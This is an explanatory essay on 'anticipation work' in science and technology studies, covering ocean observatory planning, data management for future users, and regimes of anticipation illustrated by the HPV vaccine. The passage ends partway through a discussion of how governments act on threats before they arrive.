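# Anticipation work and the values in it: how people who build technology prepare for its future

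## What is anticipation work?

Anticipation work is the everyday labour by which a group forms expectations of the future, builds paths toward them and maintains them as conditions change. Engineers do it when they design an observatory that will sit on the seabed for decades. They have to choose its sensors and cables based on how fast they expect salt water to corrode the metal and which measurements they think scientists will still want after the present team has retired. Baggeroer et al. (2018) list corrosion and the high cost of equipment among the difficulties of building such observatories. Mistakes are hard to undo, because a sensor missing in the first year leaves a gap in the record that no later team can fill.

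The term comes from *Anticipation Work* (Steinhardt and Jackson, 2015), a study of ocean scientists, and its definition has three parts. A group has to form an expectation that its members can share. The observatory's planners may start with different pictures of it, one imagining an earthquake station and another a permanent laboratory for ocean chemistry, and they need meetings, drafts and persuasion before they are planning for the same future. The group also has to build a path from its present situation to that future by writing the funding proposal, deciding the order in which to test the parts and training the people who will run the instrument. Finally, it has to maintain the expectation. Over twenty years, a funder may cut the budget, a supplier may stop making a component, or the scientist who championed the project may move away, and each time somebody has to rework the plan and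 convince the others that it is still worth pursuing.

Expectations need maintenance because they soon stop guiding people if nobody updates them. *Patterns, anticipation and participatory futures* (2020), a paper on design methods, compares the whole process of anticipation work to a water cycle in which unexpected things happen, people change their expectations in response, and planning starts again.

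Anticipation work can concern the near future as well as the distant one. *Cultivating Altruism Around Computing Resources* (Cohoon, Kabir and colleagues, 2023) applies the term to researchers who use CloudLab, a shared set of computers for cloud computing experiments, where time on the machines is scarce. Through observation and 15 interviews, the team found that users planned around publication deadlines and around one another. Some users even shared time that the platform had allocated to them personally, which surprised the team. They propose that CloudLab show users their peers' progress toward deadlines as well as who has reserved what. This would give users better information on which to base their expectations.

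Anticipation work is different from "anticipatory work", despite the similar name. *Anticipatory Work* (2015), an article in the journal *Organization Science*, describes how the need to present knowledge to other groups shapes the way a group works internally. For example, engineers do anticipatory work when they simplify their charts because they know the finance department will read them. In anticipation work, a group looks ahead to a state of the world and tries to bring it about or be ready for it. A team drafting a funding proposal may well be doing both at once.

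Three academic fields use the concept of anticipation work. Computer-supported cooperative work (CSCW) examines how people work together and what computers must do to support them. Steinhardt and Jackson presented their study at the 2015 CSCW conference. Human-computer interaction (HCI) studies how people use computers and how designers can make computers serve them better. Science and technology studies (STS) looks at how societies and their science and technology shape each other.

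### Why scholars call it work

An older concept, articulation work, gave CSCW scholars a reason to treat looking ahead as part of the work rather than something people do before it starts. Articulation work is the often unnoticed effort of fitting together the tasks of people who work jointly. The sociologist Anselm Strauss developed the idea in studies of medical work. *Data Integration as Coordination* (Neang, Sutherland and colleagues, 2020) repeats a definition from that tradition, "the work of making work go well", and contrasts it with primary work, the task a person is there to do. Operating is a surgeon's primary work, for example, while someone else does the articulation work of making sure the room, the instruments and the anaesthetist are ready on time.

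Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star give a more everyday example in *From Articulation Work to Categorical Work*. The host of a talk has forgotten to order a projector and must find out whether there is time to print the slides as a handout. They see much of this juggling in the work of head nurses, secretaries and air traffic controllers, and in the lives of parents.

Bowker and Star describe articulation work as something people do in real time, once the unexpected has happened. Anticipation work comes earlier, sometimes decades earlier, and the situation it prepares for may never arise. The boundary between the two is not sharp. Neang and colleagues followed oceanographers who were building a shared atlas of marine data from satellites, research ships and computer models. They found that some of the hardest work came before the scientists had any technical problem to solve, when they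 had to work out whose data might be useful to whom, and for what. Researchers in this tradition call the work of creating a common field of work "synergizing". It seems to require some shared idea of what the collaboration might become.

The concept of anticipation work draws on the older concept of articulation work, mainly for its warning about what people fail to notice. *Matched Starts, Divergent Objects* (2026) says articulation work mattered to CSCW because it named activity that has no deliverable of its own and that analysts of tasks had therefore missed. In *Layers of Silence, Arenas of Voice* (1999), Star and Strauss argue that no work is visible or invisible in itself. People see work through indicators, such as straining muscles or a finished object, and the indicators that count vary with the setting. A meeting at which six people finally agree on the purpose of an observatory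 provides very few such indicators.

Being overlooked has practical consequences. *A Web on the Wind* (Nardi, 1998) describes how Apple closed its corporate library during a round of budget cuts. In September 1997, as part of a last attempt by the library's defenders to save it, a senior executive visited and asked its head, "The engineers should already know all this, shouldn't they?" Nardi attributes the closure partly to the invisibility of the librarians' work. When managers reorganise, they allot time and staff to the work they can see and tend to leave out the rest.

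This problem seems worse for anticipation work. An engineer who asked an Apple librarian a question at least got an answer. If the observatory team prevents a cable from breaking by picking a better alloy, the result of its work is that nothing happens.

Plenty of anticipation is visible. Companies publish roadmaps, and many employ people with "strategy" in their job titles. A roadmap is an indicator in Star and Strauss's sense, and the people who draft it may get full credit for it. The people who spend the next ten years adjusting it, explaining it to new colleagues and defending its budget probably will not. The claim that anticipation work is invisible therefore applies most strongly to maintenance and less to forming expectations, which often produces a document.

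Another worry is that the word "work" has come to mean any activity at all. *Matched Starts, Divergent Objects* cites a reply from the CSCW theorist Kjeld Schmidt, who argued that coordination is part of work, not something left over once the real tasks are done. Schmidt and Liam Bannon later added that better tools shift the effort of coordination elsewhere rather than remove it. If the same holds for anticipation, an organisation that buys forecasting software will still need people to decide what to forecast and to persuade others to act on the result.

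Hidden work need not always be made visible. Nardi treats visibility as neither good nor bad in itself. *Towards Creating Infrastructures for Values and Ethics Work* (2025), a paper on attempts to address ethical concerns in software development, suggests that companies could change their performance evaluations to count some of this work. But it also repeats Star and Strauss's caution that once managers can see a kind of work, they can monitor the people who do it.

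### Anticipation and prediction

A prediction states what will happen, and it is right if that happens. Suppose the engineers predict that their cable will corrode through in its eighth year. If the cable is still sound in the ninth year, their prediction was wrong, even if someone acted to prevent the corrosion.

Anticipation has a different standard of success, since its purpose is to prepare people to act. If the engineers believe their own forecast and pay for a more resistant metal, and the cable then lasts for thirty years, the forecast is false because they acted on it. It has failed as a prediction but succeeded about as well as anticipation can.

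A defender of prediction could fairly reply that the engineers believed only that the cable would fail in its eighth year if they kept the ordinary metal. Changing the metal doesn't refute that conditional prediction. On this view, good anticipation is just accurate conditional predictions combined with sensible decisions.

The reply is sound as far as it goes, but it makes the prediction harder to check. Because the engineers didn't keep the ordinary metal, they can't tell from the cable's survival whether their foresight saved it or it was never in danger. They can test this by hanging a strip of the ordinary metal beside the cable and inspecting it every year. Most preparations for the future can't be tested this way. If a town changes its plans because it expects a new technology to empty its high street, it can't observe what would have happened under the old plans.

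Forecasts can also help cause the events they predict. *Good intentions, unintended consequences* (2024), a study of the harms of forecasting, notes that people's reactions to a forecast sometimes cause the harm, and gives bank runs as an example. Depositors who hear that a bank is about to fail withdraw their money, and the withdrawals may bring down a bank that would otherwise have survived, making the forecast accurate but harmful.

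Anticipation still needs predictions. The engineers could not have chosen a metal sensibly without a decent estimate of how fast each candidate corrodes. But people can also engage with the future in ways that do not depend on forecasting it correctly. *Ethics Readiness of Technology* (2025) makes this point about anticipatory ethics, the ethical assessment of a technology before its uses and effects are known. It describes explorative, strategic and critical modes of anticipation alongside the predictive one. Roughly, in the explorative mode people lay out several possible futures without claiming that any of them is the likely one. In the strategic mode they work out what steps would lead to a future they prefer, and in the critical mode they examine the assumptions behind a popular vision of the future.

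Groves (2016) moves even further from forecasting, treating anticipation as a capacity that takes more forms than images and descriptions of the future. At the observatory, this would include the store of spare connectors on shore and the technicians' habit of leaving a few ports free for instruments that nobody has invented yet. Both are ways of being ready, but neither contains a statement about the future that could turn out true or false.

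### Where values enter

*Patterns, anticipation and participatory futures* holds that anticipation requires choices about the future people envision, including its values, and about the process of envisioning it. For example, the tasks that Baggeroer et al. mention for ocean observatories include measuring how much carbon dioxide the sea absorbs and tracking tsunamis. If the budget covers instruments for only one of these tasks, the engineers can find out what each instrument costs and how long it will last, but they can't determine from such information whether a better understanding of the climate matters more than earlier warning for people on the coast.

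A judgement or choice is value-laden when it depends on views about what is good, important or owed to someone, and not on facts alone. The choice between carbon and tsunamis is value-laden. The statement that a sensor is "reliable enough" is also value-laden, though less obviously, because how much failure is acceptable depends on the consequences of a failure and on who would bear them. A sensor that drops out for a week each year may be good enough for a thirty-year climate record but unacceptable in a warning system.

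A normative claim is about what ought to be, rather than what is or will be. "The team ought to buy the sturdier sensor" is a normative claim, while "The sensor will fail within five years" is a prediction.

A value-laden process can produce a forecast that is not itself a normative claim. Somebody decided that the sensor's lifetime was worth forecasting and that some other question was not. The forecast may be no less accurate for that, and it still does not tell anyone what to do. Someone who thinks that anticipation always carries a view about which future people should want therefore needs a further argument. That argument is easier to make when the group foresees a harm, because to call an event a harm is to judge that it would be bad for someone.

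## What did Steinhardt and Jackson find among ocean scientists?

Steinhardt and Jackson drew a concept from the ocean sciences rather than a measurement. In their 2015 paper, subtitled "Cultivating Vision in Collective Practice", they argued that scientists who share a vision of the future have made it together and must maintain it together. Tian (2025), in *From Sea to Servers*, a dissertation on how oceanographers manage their data, takes from the paper the idea that such collective practices orient people and things in many places towards a specific vision of the future. A sensor off Greenland, a research ship and a database in California, for example, will produce a usable record only if people have set them up for the same later use.

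This research used ethnography, which means spending time with people as they work and talking to them about it. The method is good at showing that a kind of work exists and how people do it. If even one group of scientists has to keep repairing its shared vision, then such visions don't always last without upkeep. But a single case can't show how much of a scientist's week this work takes up, whether oceanographers do more of it than astronomers, or whether projects turn out better when people put more effort into anticipation. To test the last of these, a researcher would need several similar projects that differed only in that effort, and a national ocean observatory has few close equivalents. An ethnographer who joins a project in its planning years will also see a lot of planning, which may make anticipation work look more prominent than it is over the project's whole life.

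Cohoon and colleagues also found the concept of anticipation work useful for the users of CloudLab, who look ahead to the next publication deadline rather than to the next generation of scientists. But a concept loose enough to fit both settings probably explains less about either one. The distinctive problem in the ocean sciences is the length of time involved, which Jackson had been working on for several years before 2015.

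### Rhythms and plans

Jackson, Ribes and Buyuktur (2010), in *Exploring Collaborative Rhythm*, observed that researchers had learned a good deal about distance from studies of large scientific collaborations, but rather little about time. In a later version of the work, *Collaborative rhythm*, Jackson, Ribes and colleagues (2011) distinguished four rhythms that a collaboration must align. Organisational rhythms are those of institutions, such as a funder's budget year. Infrastructural rhythms are those of the equipment and systems scientists rely on, including the time it takes to build and replace them. Biographical rhythms are those of individual lives and careers. Phenomenal rhythms are those of what the scientists study, such as a tide that turns twice a day or a volcano that erupts once a decade.

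Problems arise when these rhythms do not match. For example, a doctoral student may need results within four years, while the funder reviews its budget every year, a ship can reach the mooring only in summer, and the current under study shifts over decades. Somebody has to create a common schedule, and it will suit some of these rhythms better than others. If the team designs the project around the student, it may stop measuring before the current has shifted noticeably.

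In *Reconciling rhythms*, Steinhardt and Jackson (2014) studied the plans scientists use to try to make such a schedule. They called plans "scalar vehicles", meaning that they carry commitments between different scales of place, time and organisation. According to Tian, plans do this by coordinating people and materials over distances and periods that less formal arrangements could not handle, and by balancing the interests of individuals, institutions and whole fields. The balance often fails in practice, but the plan still records the participants' best attempt, and a reader can learn from it what a local group had to change to fit into the larger programme.

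Helena Karasti and colleagues distinguished two time spans that planners have to reconcile, project time and infrastructure time. Their 2010 study followed the development of an ecological metadata standard, an agreed way of describing data so that strangers can use it. As Tian summarises their distinction, project time lasts three to five years, while infrastructure time lasts at least several decades and perhaps as long as 200 years. Karasti and colleagues accepted that digital infrastructure may change faster than other kinds, but they still expected it to last for decades. They also thought the two time spans could support each other. A three-year grant can pay for one component of a thirty-year system if whoever writes the proposal has the system in mind.

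The figure of 200 years also appears in work by Paul Edwards and colleagues. Tian reads them as describing how long the habits behind today's scientific databases have been developing. Naturalists began to build vast collections in the nineteenth century, and modern data archives continue the practice. On this reading, the figure describes the past and gives no reason to expect any particular archive to survive until the 2200s.

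### The Ocean Observatories Initiative

The Ocean Observatories Initiative (OOI) is a network of instruments in the Atlantic, the Pacific and the Southern Ocean, paid for mainly by the US National Science Foundation (NSF). In a dissertation on big data in environmental research, Hanwahr traces the OOI's history through workshop reports and planning documents. This evidence is separate from Steinhardt and Jackson's fieldwork, and it shows what forming, pursuing and maintaining an expectation can involve when fulfilling it is expensive.

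American oceanographers were discussing a digital observatory as early as 1988. In January 2000, scientists from several disciplines met for three days in Islamorada, Florida, to consider a network of observatories on the seafloor. The NSF wanted to know whether the observatories would meet the future needs of ocean research and how much scientists supported them. Hanwahr points out that this was a chicken-and-egg problem. A large investment in observatories would shape research for decades, so the scientists were trying to forecast needs that their own recommendation would help create.

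The report that followed, *Illuminating the Hidden Planet*, described the community as "enthusiastic and supportive". Hanwahr calls this hardly surprising in a document that recommended extensive NSF funding for oceanography. A meeting of people who stand to gain from an instrument is a poor way to find out whether others would rather have spent the money differently, though the enthusiasm may have been sincere.

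Turning the idea into a construction project took most of a decade. The National Science Board, which oversees the NSF, approved the OOI as a major construction project in late 2000, but there was not yet money to build it. In 2002 the NSF funded a test site in Monterey Bay. A project office opened in 2004 and published a science plan the following year. In 2006 the oceanographers met in Salt Lake City to work on a design, which they revised after review. Contracts for the main components followed in 2007, and construction funding began in September 2009. By then, a student who had attended the Florida meeting could have finished a doctorate and be looking for a permanent job.

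Hanwahr notes that while the planners were at work, databases grew more powerful at a rate that no marine scientist could have foreseen when the planning began. This was awkward because the network depended on software to combine data from very different instruments into a single source. The software arrived late, and the project had to overhaul its arrangements with the provider close to the network's planned completion date.

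The final design had six arrays of instruments that send data by satellite: Endurance, Pioneer, Station Papa, Irminger Sea, Argentine Basin and Southern Ocean. It also had a seabed cable connecting instruments at Axial Seamount, an underwater volcano, to the shore at Pacific City, Oregon. Nautilus' *The Ocean Gets Big Data*, a magazine interview about the network, puts the cost at $386 million over ten years and the running costs at about a sixth of the NSF's budget for ocean sciences.

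These sums explain part of the pressure to commit early, since nobody was going to pay for a second network if the first was in the wrong places. The rest comes from the kind of data involved. *Hidden Planet* described observatories as especially promising for long series of observations, which are hard to assemble from ships. But a long series is useful only if the instruments keep measuring comparable things in the same place, so the planners had to pick the places and the sensors at the start.

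The OOI is a less rigid commitment than a bridge or a dam. The scientist in the Nautilus interview describes the arrays as "moveable assets", essentially giant moorings that a ship could pick up and take elsewhere. The planners also tried to limit the damage from a bad guess by choosing sites that represented wider regions of the ocean. But moving a mooring still ends the record at the old site, and a cable to a volcano is of little use anywhere else.

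The expectation proved difficult to maintain almost immediately after the network was completed, when, according to Hanwahr, the NSF dramatically cut its infrastructure funding. Hanwahr blames a mismatch between the funding system, which works in periods of five to ten years, and the observatory, which needs support for much longer. In Karasti and colleagues' terms, the observatory needed funding on infrastructure time, but the NSF's budget runs closer to project time. Hanwahr adds that people notice when a road or bridge falls into disrepair because it can hurt them, but they are less likely to protest over a neglected observatory, which endangers nobody.

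The planners were still persuading people after the instruments were in the water. Twenty years after the Florida meeting, the Ocean Observatories Initiative Facility Board's *OOI* (2020), a draft science plan, carried the longer title "Exciting Science Opportunities using OOI Data". Its cover shows a mooring's stretch hose, which lets the buoy move with the wind and waves without disturbing the instruments' flotation sphere below. The planners had no equally simple way to prepare for a funder changing its mind as the engineers had for rough water.

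### Whose science the instruments serve

The 2007 contracts went mostly to well-established centres. The University of Washington received the grant for the cabled observatory, and the University of California, San Diego, close to the Scripps Institution of Oceanography, received the one for the digital infrastructure. The Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution took on the coastal and global arrays. Hanwahr found no major controversy in the workshop reports over where to put the instruments or who should run them. One likely reason is that the big institutions divided the work between them and each could keep its existing research priorities.

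This suggests that a group may come to share a vision because the plan gives each powerful member what they already wanted. The evidence is thin, since official workshop reports are a poor source on quarrels, and people who lost an argument early may not have been invited to the next workshop. Still, the division of labour fits the idea of a plan as a way to balance interests, in this case those of the institutions that took part.

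Claims about scientific need can involve value judgements even when they sound purely factual. John Delaney of the University of Washington, who gave the keynote lecture in Florida, later wrote that people had "chronically under-sampled" the ocean. Hanwahr objects that this language treats the ocean as a source of information to be put in a database. The term also depends on what someone values knowing, since a ship's captain may have plenty of measurements where someone studying underwater volcanoes has too few.

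Hanwahr goes further and finds a political choice in the *Hidden Planet* report. Because the report refers to "assessment and mitigation" and not to prevention, Hanwahr concludes that its authors had given up on preventing harmful climate change and wanted observatories to help manage its effects. The passage Hanwahr quotes does not really support this. It applies those words to natural hazards such as earthquakes and tsunamis, which nobody can prevent, and lists the ocean's role in climate change as a separate topic. Planners can build a political outlook into a forecast of research needs, but this wording is weak evidence that these planners did.

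The same report also promised advances in marine biotechnology. At the time, the hope of valuable new drugs from the sea was a popular argument for funding oceanography, but Hanwahr says the benefits failed to materialise. The promise may still have helped to win support, since an expectation can influence planning long before anybody finds out whether it was right.

Scientists also compete for shared equipment. *Ship space to database*, a study of research on life beneath the seafloor, describes how several fields compete for places on scientific drilling cruises. They need room for their people and equipment, a share of the sediment and rock cores the ship brings up, and time from the staff who look after the cores. When planners give a berth to a microbiologist instead of a geologist, they are partly deciding which field will have new material to work on.

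People outside science had much less say. Steinhardt, who now publishes as Stephanie Jordan, examined their position in later work on the polar oceans. *Coalition Science* (2025), by Jordan and Lieberman, draws on more than 20 hours of interviews with 15 people who worked in and around the Arctic, many of whom deployed and maintained instruments. Because the pandemic made visits impossible, Jordan sent the laboratories a weatherproof kit with a GoPro camera, which yielded another 20 hours of recordings.

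One project manager described a buoy at the head of an underwater canyon, in an excellent fishing spot on the edge of a reserve. Fishers started sailing out to the buoy to fish, a use no scientist had planned. They also asked the project to move it, but the manager was reluctant to do work for them that did not serve the science. Jordan and Lieberman note that scientists do not traditionally give fishers a say in where instruments go or what they measure.

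Scientists do, however, mention fishers when they explain why their research matters. One lead investigator told Jordan that the fishing industry could use observatory data to track fish migration. Jordan and Lieberman found no evidence that fishers had asked for this. Another participant admitted that outsiders would have to be very dedicated to use recordings from underwater microphones, because the files are so large. Jordan and Lieberman conclude that the scientists had planned for the benefit of a hypothetical fisher.

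Their own evidence has a similar gap, because it comes from scientists and engineers. It shows convincingly that researchers spoke for fishers without consulting them, but it can't show what the fishers would have said. Steinhardt and Jackson acknowledge that the paper focuses on scientific perspectives, and they describe later data collection that starts from coastal and indigenous communities. They are also open about wanting to change ocean science as well as describe it. They propose "coalition science", in which researchers involve the people who share a site in designing an experiment and stay in touch with them afterwards.

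There is a practical argument for their proposal as well as a moral one, because the instruments stay in use for so long. Once a buoy has been in place for some years, moving it for the sake of fishers would interrupt the data record, so the scientists would have a good reason to refuse. Before deployment, choosing a different location might take almost no extra effort. People who are consulted late are therefore at a disadvantage even when everyone acts reasonably.

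### Careers and upkeep

Many ocean scientists live on what they call soft money, income that depends on winning grants. Participants in Jordan and Lieberman's study said this pushes them to start new projects quickly, because their families and mortgages depend on the next award. Jordan and Lieberman argue that funding and status go to scientists who build new things. The people who look after the instruments are often paid less and may never be named on a publication. Jordan had already argued in a 2018 dissertation, *The Instrumented Ocean*, that oceanographers' enthusiasm for new instruments leads them to overlook how maintenance helps produce knowledge.

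Oxygen sensors become less sensitive with age, so their readings drift downwards. Living things in the water also lower the oxygen level when they respire, so a scientist who has not kept the sensor calibrated may mistake this drift for a biological event. In a case like this, maintenance is part of finding out what is happening in the sea and is hard to separate from the science.

Scientists do try to separate maintenance from science. One participant described it as a crisis that the NSF was spending "more money to support operations and maintenance than they are paying for science". Jordan and Lieberman take the remark to show that the speaker could not see maintenance as science. That seems to be what the words imply, but the complaint is partly reasonable. The money that sends a ship to service a mooring cannot also pay a biologist whose questions have nothing to do with the mooring.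 When an observatory's running costs take up a large share of a field's budget, scientists who never wanted the observatory have less money for their own work because the field is funding other people's vision of the future.

Upkeep also depends on unplanned help. The project manager of a US national observatory told the researchers that the first two winters after deployment were calm. Then, in December 2015, a storm carried off a buoy from a site off the coast of Washington state, and the current took it north to Vancouver Island, where a nearby ship on a student cruise picked it up. The same thing happened the next winter, when there were 40-foot waves for days, and the team recovered the buoy with help from people at the Bamfield Marine Station on the island.

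Another engineer had a more regular arrangement with the owner of a recreational fishing boat, who had rigged it for scientific work. Commercial boats were harder to hire. Some could lift the equipment, but their crews earned more from a day's fishing than the project could pay. The engineers' plan for recovering a drifting mooring therefore depended on a personal relationship that someone had to maintain.

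### Data for people who have not asked yet

Oceanographers have to anticipate what future users will need from their data as well as from their instruments. Tian examines this through the idea of "planned hindsight", a phrase from a 1984 report on collections of frozen animal tissue. The report's editors, the taxonomists Herbert Dessauer and Mark Hafner, worried that researchers were freezing samples for their own projects without a common plan. They wanted scientists to collect with future investigators in mind, so that those investigators could look back and find what they needed. The historian Joanna Radin, whose account Tian follows, calls this reasoning "prophecy and prognosis", because the promised value of frozen samples justifies storing them now, though nobody can know in advance what that value will be.

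Similarly, the NSF has required every proposal since 2011 to include a data management plan, which explains how the researchers will store and share their data. Oceanographers already had a rule of this kind. The World Ocean Circulation Experiment, an international survey that ran from 1990 to 2002, required participants to release data within two years of collection. This was unusual at the time, and the two-year limit is still in the NSF's ocean sciences policy.

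Tian studied a collection of these plans and interviewed researchers and data managers. The policy is written as if all data will remain available, but the plans describe three different futures. Physical samples tend to have a "secluded" future, because institutional support is uneven and the samples often stay with the scientist who collected them. Computer models have a "splintered" future, with enormous outputs, ageing code and access that varies from one part to the next. Uncommon kinds of data have a "speculative" future, in which researchers improvise ways of sharing them. The plans record only what researchers intended, so what actually happens to the data may be even more uneven.

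In interviews, researchers told Tian that managing data was tedious and hard to prioritise, even when they understood why it mattered. Tian explains this with the sociologist Elizabeth Shove's argument that a well-established practice comes with shared conventions about when to do it, in what order and for how long. Fieldwork and publishing have such conventions, but data management mostly does not, so researchers leave it until the end of a project, when the money is running out. Some have begun to prepare data for sharing while the research is under way.

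Even under a rule to preserve everything, people favor some data over others, if only by spending an afternoon on one dataset and leaving another on an old hard drive. The rule looks neutral because nobody has to say which data matter most. Tian argues for a more selective form of planned hindsight. This would make the choice explicit, but it would also require today's oceanographers to judge which questions their successors ought to care about.

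Tian also found that researchers and data managers expect data archives, even fairly new ones, to fail, and plan for their closure. Tian argues that this helps the data last. A data manager who assumes an archive will shut down has a reason to find somewhere else to keep its contents while there is still money to move them.

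## Why does looking ahead come to feel like a duty?

The oceanographers had a practical reason to think decades ahead, because their instruments had to last that long. But many people look ahead because they feel they ought to. A healthy person who skips a routine cancer screening may feel careless, and someone without a pension may feel they owe others an explanation. Vincanne Adams, Michelle Murphy and Adele Clarke tried to account for this sense of obligation in "Anticipation: Technoscience, life, affect, temporality" (2009). Their essay appeared in *Re-tooling Subjectivities*, a journal issue on feminist science and technology studies edited by Bauchspies and Puig de la Bellacasa (2009).

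Adams, Murphy and Clarke use "regime of anticipation" to mean a social order in which the expected future governs what people must do now. It includes the sciences that produce forecasts, the institutions that act on them, and the hopes and anxieties of people who live with them. People treat the expected future as something they have to respond to, even though it may never arrive. Adams, Murphy and Clarke describe five dimensions of such a regime: injunction, abduction, optimization, preparedness and possibility.

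The injunction is the moral demand to take an uncertain future seriously. A woman invited to a mammogram is free not to go, but once the letter has arrived, not going is a decision she may have to justify to her doctor, her family or herself.

Abduction is moving back and forth between past, present and future to form a picture of what is coming. Planners deciding how much flu vaccine a health ministry should order might start with the deaths from the 1918 flu, imagine the same virus in a world with air travel, and return to this year's budget with an estimate of the doses needed. If the estimate looks too high, they might start again from the records of a milder pandemic.

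Logicians use the word "abduction" more narrowly. For the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, it meant reasoning from a surprising fact to a hypothesis that would explain it, as when someone sees a wet street and supposes that it has rained. The street is already wet, so that person can look for other signs of rain, but the planners are reasoning about an epidemic that has not happened and must place their order before they can find out whether they were right.

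Optimization is the responsibility to secure the best possible future for oneself and one's family. A woman of thirty who pays to freeze her eggs may have no fertility problem. She is trying to improve her chances, and it is never obvious when she has done enough, because she could always pay for another round.

Preparedness means living in readiness for a disaster. A family in an earthquake zone that keeps water and torches under the stairs assumes that an earthquake will come. It is preparing to get through the days afterwards, not to prevent the earthquake.

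Possibility here means the hope that grows as science and technology advance. Some parents pay a company to store blood from their newborn's umbilical cord, partly in case researchers find new uses for the stem cells in it. Each announcement of progress makes the stored blood seem more valuable, and parents who did not store any may feel they have let their child down.

The five dimensions overlap. Parents who store cord blood are also preparing for illness and trying to give their child the best possible future. The dimensions are therefore more useful as questions to ask about a case than as categories.

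### From a statistic to an obligation

Adams, Murphy and Clarke's example of the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV) combines several of these dimensions. HPV is a very common sexually transmitted virus. Most infections clear up without treatment, but some persist, and a few of those lead to cervical cancer, usually decades later. Fewer than one in a hundred American women develop the disease, and nobody can tell from this population statistic which of today's twelve-year-olds will develop it.

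The vaccine meant that people had to respond to this risk earlier. It prevents infection but does not cure an existing one, so it works best before a person becomes sexually active. In June 2006 the US authorities licensed Gardasil, a vaccine from the drug company Merck, for girls and women aged 9 to 26, and the government's advisers recommended it for girls of 11 or 12. The advisers used the records of women who had already had cancer to judge the future risk to girls who had not yet been exposed to the virus, and concluded that those girls should be vaccinated now. Adams, Murphy and Clarke call this kind of reasoning between past, future and present "abduction".

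The HPV vaccine was recommended for all girls because nobody could tell which few would later develop cancer. Every healthy girl was now seen as at risk, and her parents had something they could do about it. *Challenges of anticipation of future decisions in dementia and dementia research* distinguishes collective anticipation, for the good of people in general, from anticipation in an individual's own medical decisions. HPV vaccination involves both, because it reduces cancers across a whole population but the duty falls on each parent, who will probably never know whether the injections made any difference to their own child.

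Merck expressed this duty in the slogan of its vaccine advertisements, "One Less," in which girls declared that they would be one less person to get cervical cancer. The three doses cost about $360, and Merck had a new market every year as more girls reached the recommended age. In February 2007 the governor of Texas went further and ordered that girls get the vaccine before entering the sixth grade, although parents could opt out.

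Who had this duty depended on more than the statistic. Boys also carry and transmit HPV, which causes cancers in men too, but the US licence did not extend to boys until October 2009. For the three years before that, the task of stopping the infection fell to girls and their parents.

The case shows fairly clearly how people can turn a distant probability into a present obligation, and how a company can profit from it. Adams, Murphy and Clarke go much further, describing anticipation as a defining quality of the present age, in which speculative forecasts are displacing sciences of what is actually the case. To support that claim they would have to compare the present with an earlier age, but their essay is a work of theory with illustrations. England made smallpox vaccination compulsory for infants in 1853, so a parent's duty to vaccinate is hardly new. The long delay between the vaccination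 and the disease it is meant to prevent may be new, since Victorian parents could see smallpox around them, while the parents of 2006 were acting against a disease their daughters might get in middle age.

The case also does not show that most people felt the duty. In 2008 only about 37 per cent of American girls aged 13 to 17 had received at least one dose, and Texas legislators had overturned the governor's order within months. Some families could not easily pay for the vaccine or get to a clinic, and others refused it. Many of those who refused were probably anticipating too, because they feared side effects or thought the vaccine would encourage their daughters to have sex. A defender of the theory might cite this in its support, but if accepting the vaccine and refusing it are both signs of a regime of anticipation, it is hard to think of anything a parent could do that would count as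 evidence against one.

Parents who felt a duty to act on the forecast in 2007 seem to have been right, even though Merck profited. In Sweden, women who had the vaccine before they turned 17 later developed cervical cancer at about an eighth of the rate of unvaccinated women. The vaccine's success doesn't settle whether a forecast of harm already contains a view about which future people should want.

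### The labour of expecting

Clarke returned to the subject in "Anticipation Work: Abduction, Simplification, Hope", an essay that scholars usually date to 2016. Bowker, Timmermans and colleagues (2015) included it in *Boundary Objects and Beyond*, a volume in honour of Susan Leigh Star. In *Imagining Alternative and Better Worlds*, an interview by Fletcher and Clarke (2018), Clarke recalls meeting Star at graduate school in San Francisco in 1980. Their adviser was Anselm Strauss, the sociologist who came up with the idea of articulation work. Clarke also quotes questions Star liked to ask about science, including "Who is doing the dishes?" In the essay, Clarke brings similar curiosity to anticipation, because if people must live by an expected future, somebody has to do the work of expecting it.

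Clarke treats abduction as part of this work. For example, a mother deciding whether her daughter should have the HPV vaccine might read the leaflet, remember an aunt's illness, ring a friend whose daughter has had the injections, and try to picture her daughter at forty. She might then go back to the leaflet with a new question. This could take several evenings, but the clinic would record only whether she agreed.

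Simplification is work because people cannot act on everything they have learned, and someone has to decide what to leave out. Star had studied how scientists do this in the laboratory. A leaflet that describes Gardasil as a vaccine against cervical cancer is short and clear, but the 2006 vaccine covered only two of the virus types that cause the disease, which account for about 70 per cent of cases, so women who had received it still needed screening. If the leaflet omits this, a nurse may have to explain it years later to a patient who thought she was safe.

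In the interview with Fletcher, Clarke urges researchers to "actively work against simplification". This is consistent with the essay, because scholars usually don't have to settle for a simple picture, as a parent with an appointment on Thursday does.

Hope takes effort when little evidence supports it. *The Labor of Hope* describes Gamal, a young man struggling in Egypt's labour market, who insists that "you need to keep hope" and calls giving up weak. For Gamal, hope is a task a person can fail at. He has made this demand his own and applies it to himself and other young men without any company or government agency having to remind him.

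Clarke uses the phrase "anticipation work" differently from Steinhardt and Jackson, though both versions draw partly on Strauss's studies of work. Steinhardt and Jackson apply it to groups, like the ocean scientists, that are trying to bring about a shared future. Clarke's version grew out of medical sociology, feminist research and the earlier theory of regimes. It applies to a single patient as easily as to an entire health system, and the patient is often coping with a future that other people have forecast. Unlike an oceanographer, who can argue for a different observatory at the next planning meeting, the patient has no say in the prognosis.

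The two versions also divide the work differently. Steinhardt and Jackson treat maintaining expectations as a separate part of it, while Clarke has no separate term for this. Clarke's closest term is probably hope, although a person can keep a plan going for years out of habit or contractual obligation without being especially hopeful.

### Acting on a threat before it arrives

In *Preemption, precaution, preparedness* (2010), the geographer Ben Anderson examined the same obligation as it applies to governments. He asked how liberal democracies justify acting now because of events that may never happen, using terrorism, climate change and epidemics as his main examples. He answered by dividing anticipatory action into styles, practices and logics.

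Styles are general ways of talking about what sort of thing the future is. An insurer who estimates next year's fires from the last fifty years of fires assumes that the future will resemble the past. Anderson thinks a newer style, in which officials treat the future as a surprise, is now supplementing this one. If the past is a poor guide, they have to imagine many possible events, including improbable ones, and keep looking for any they have missed. This helps explain why the duty to look ahead can seem endless.

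Practices such as calculation and imagination make a particular future vivid enough to act on. The firm Risk Management Solutions uses a model to generate about 2,000 possible pandemics, each with its own infectiousness, lethality and place of origin, and estimate the losses across all of them. The British government's Foresight programme published four scenarios about transport and other infrastructure in a changed climate, with an artist's impression and short stories about the people living in each one. One scenario, "tribal trading", described empty cities and clusters of rural communities.

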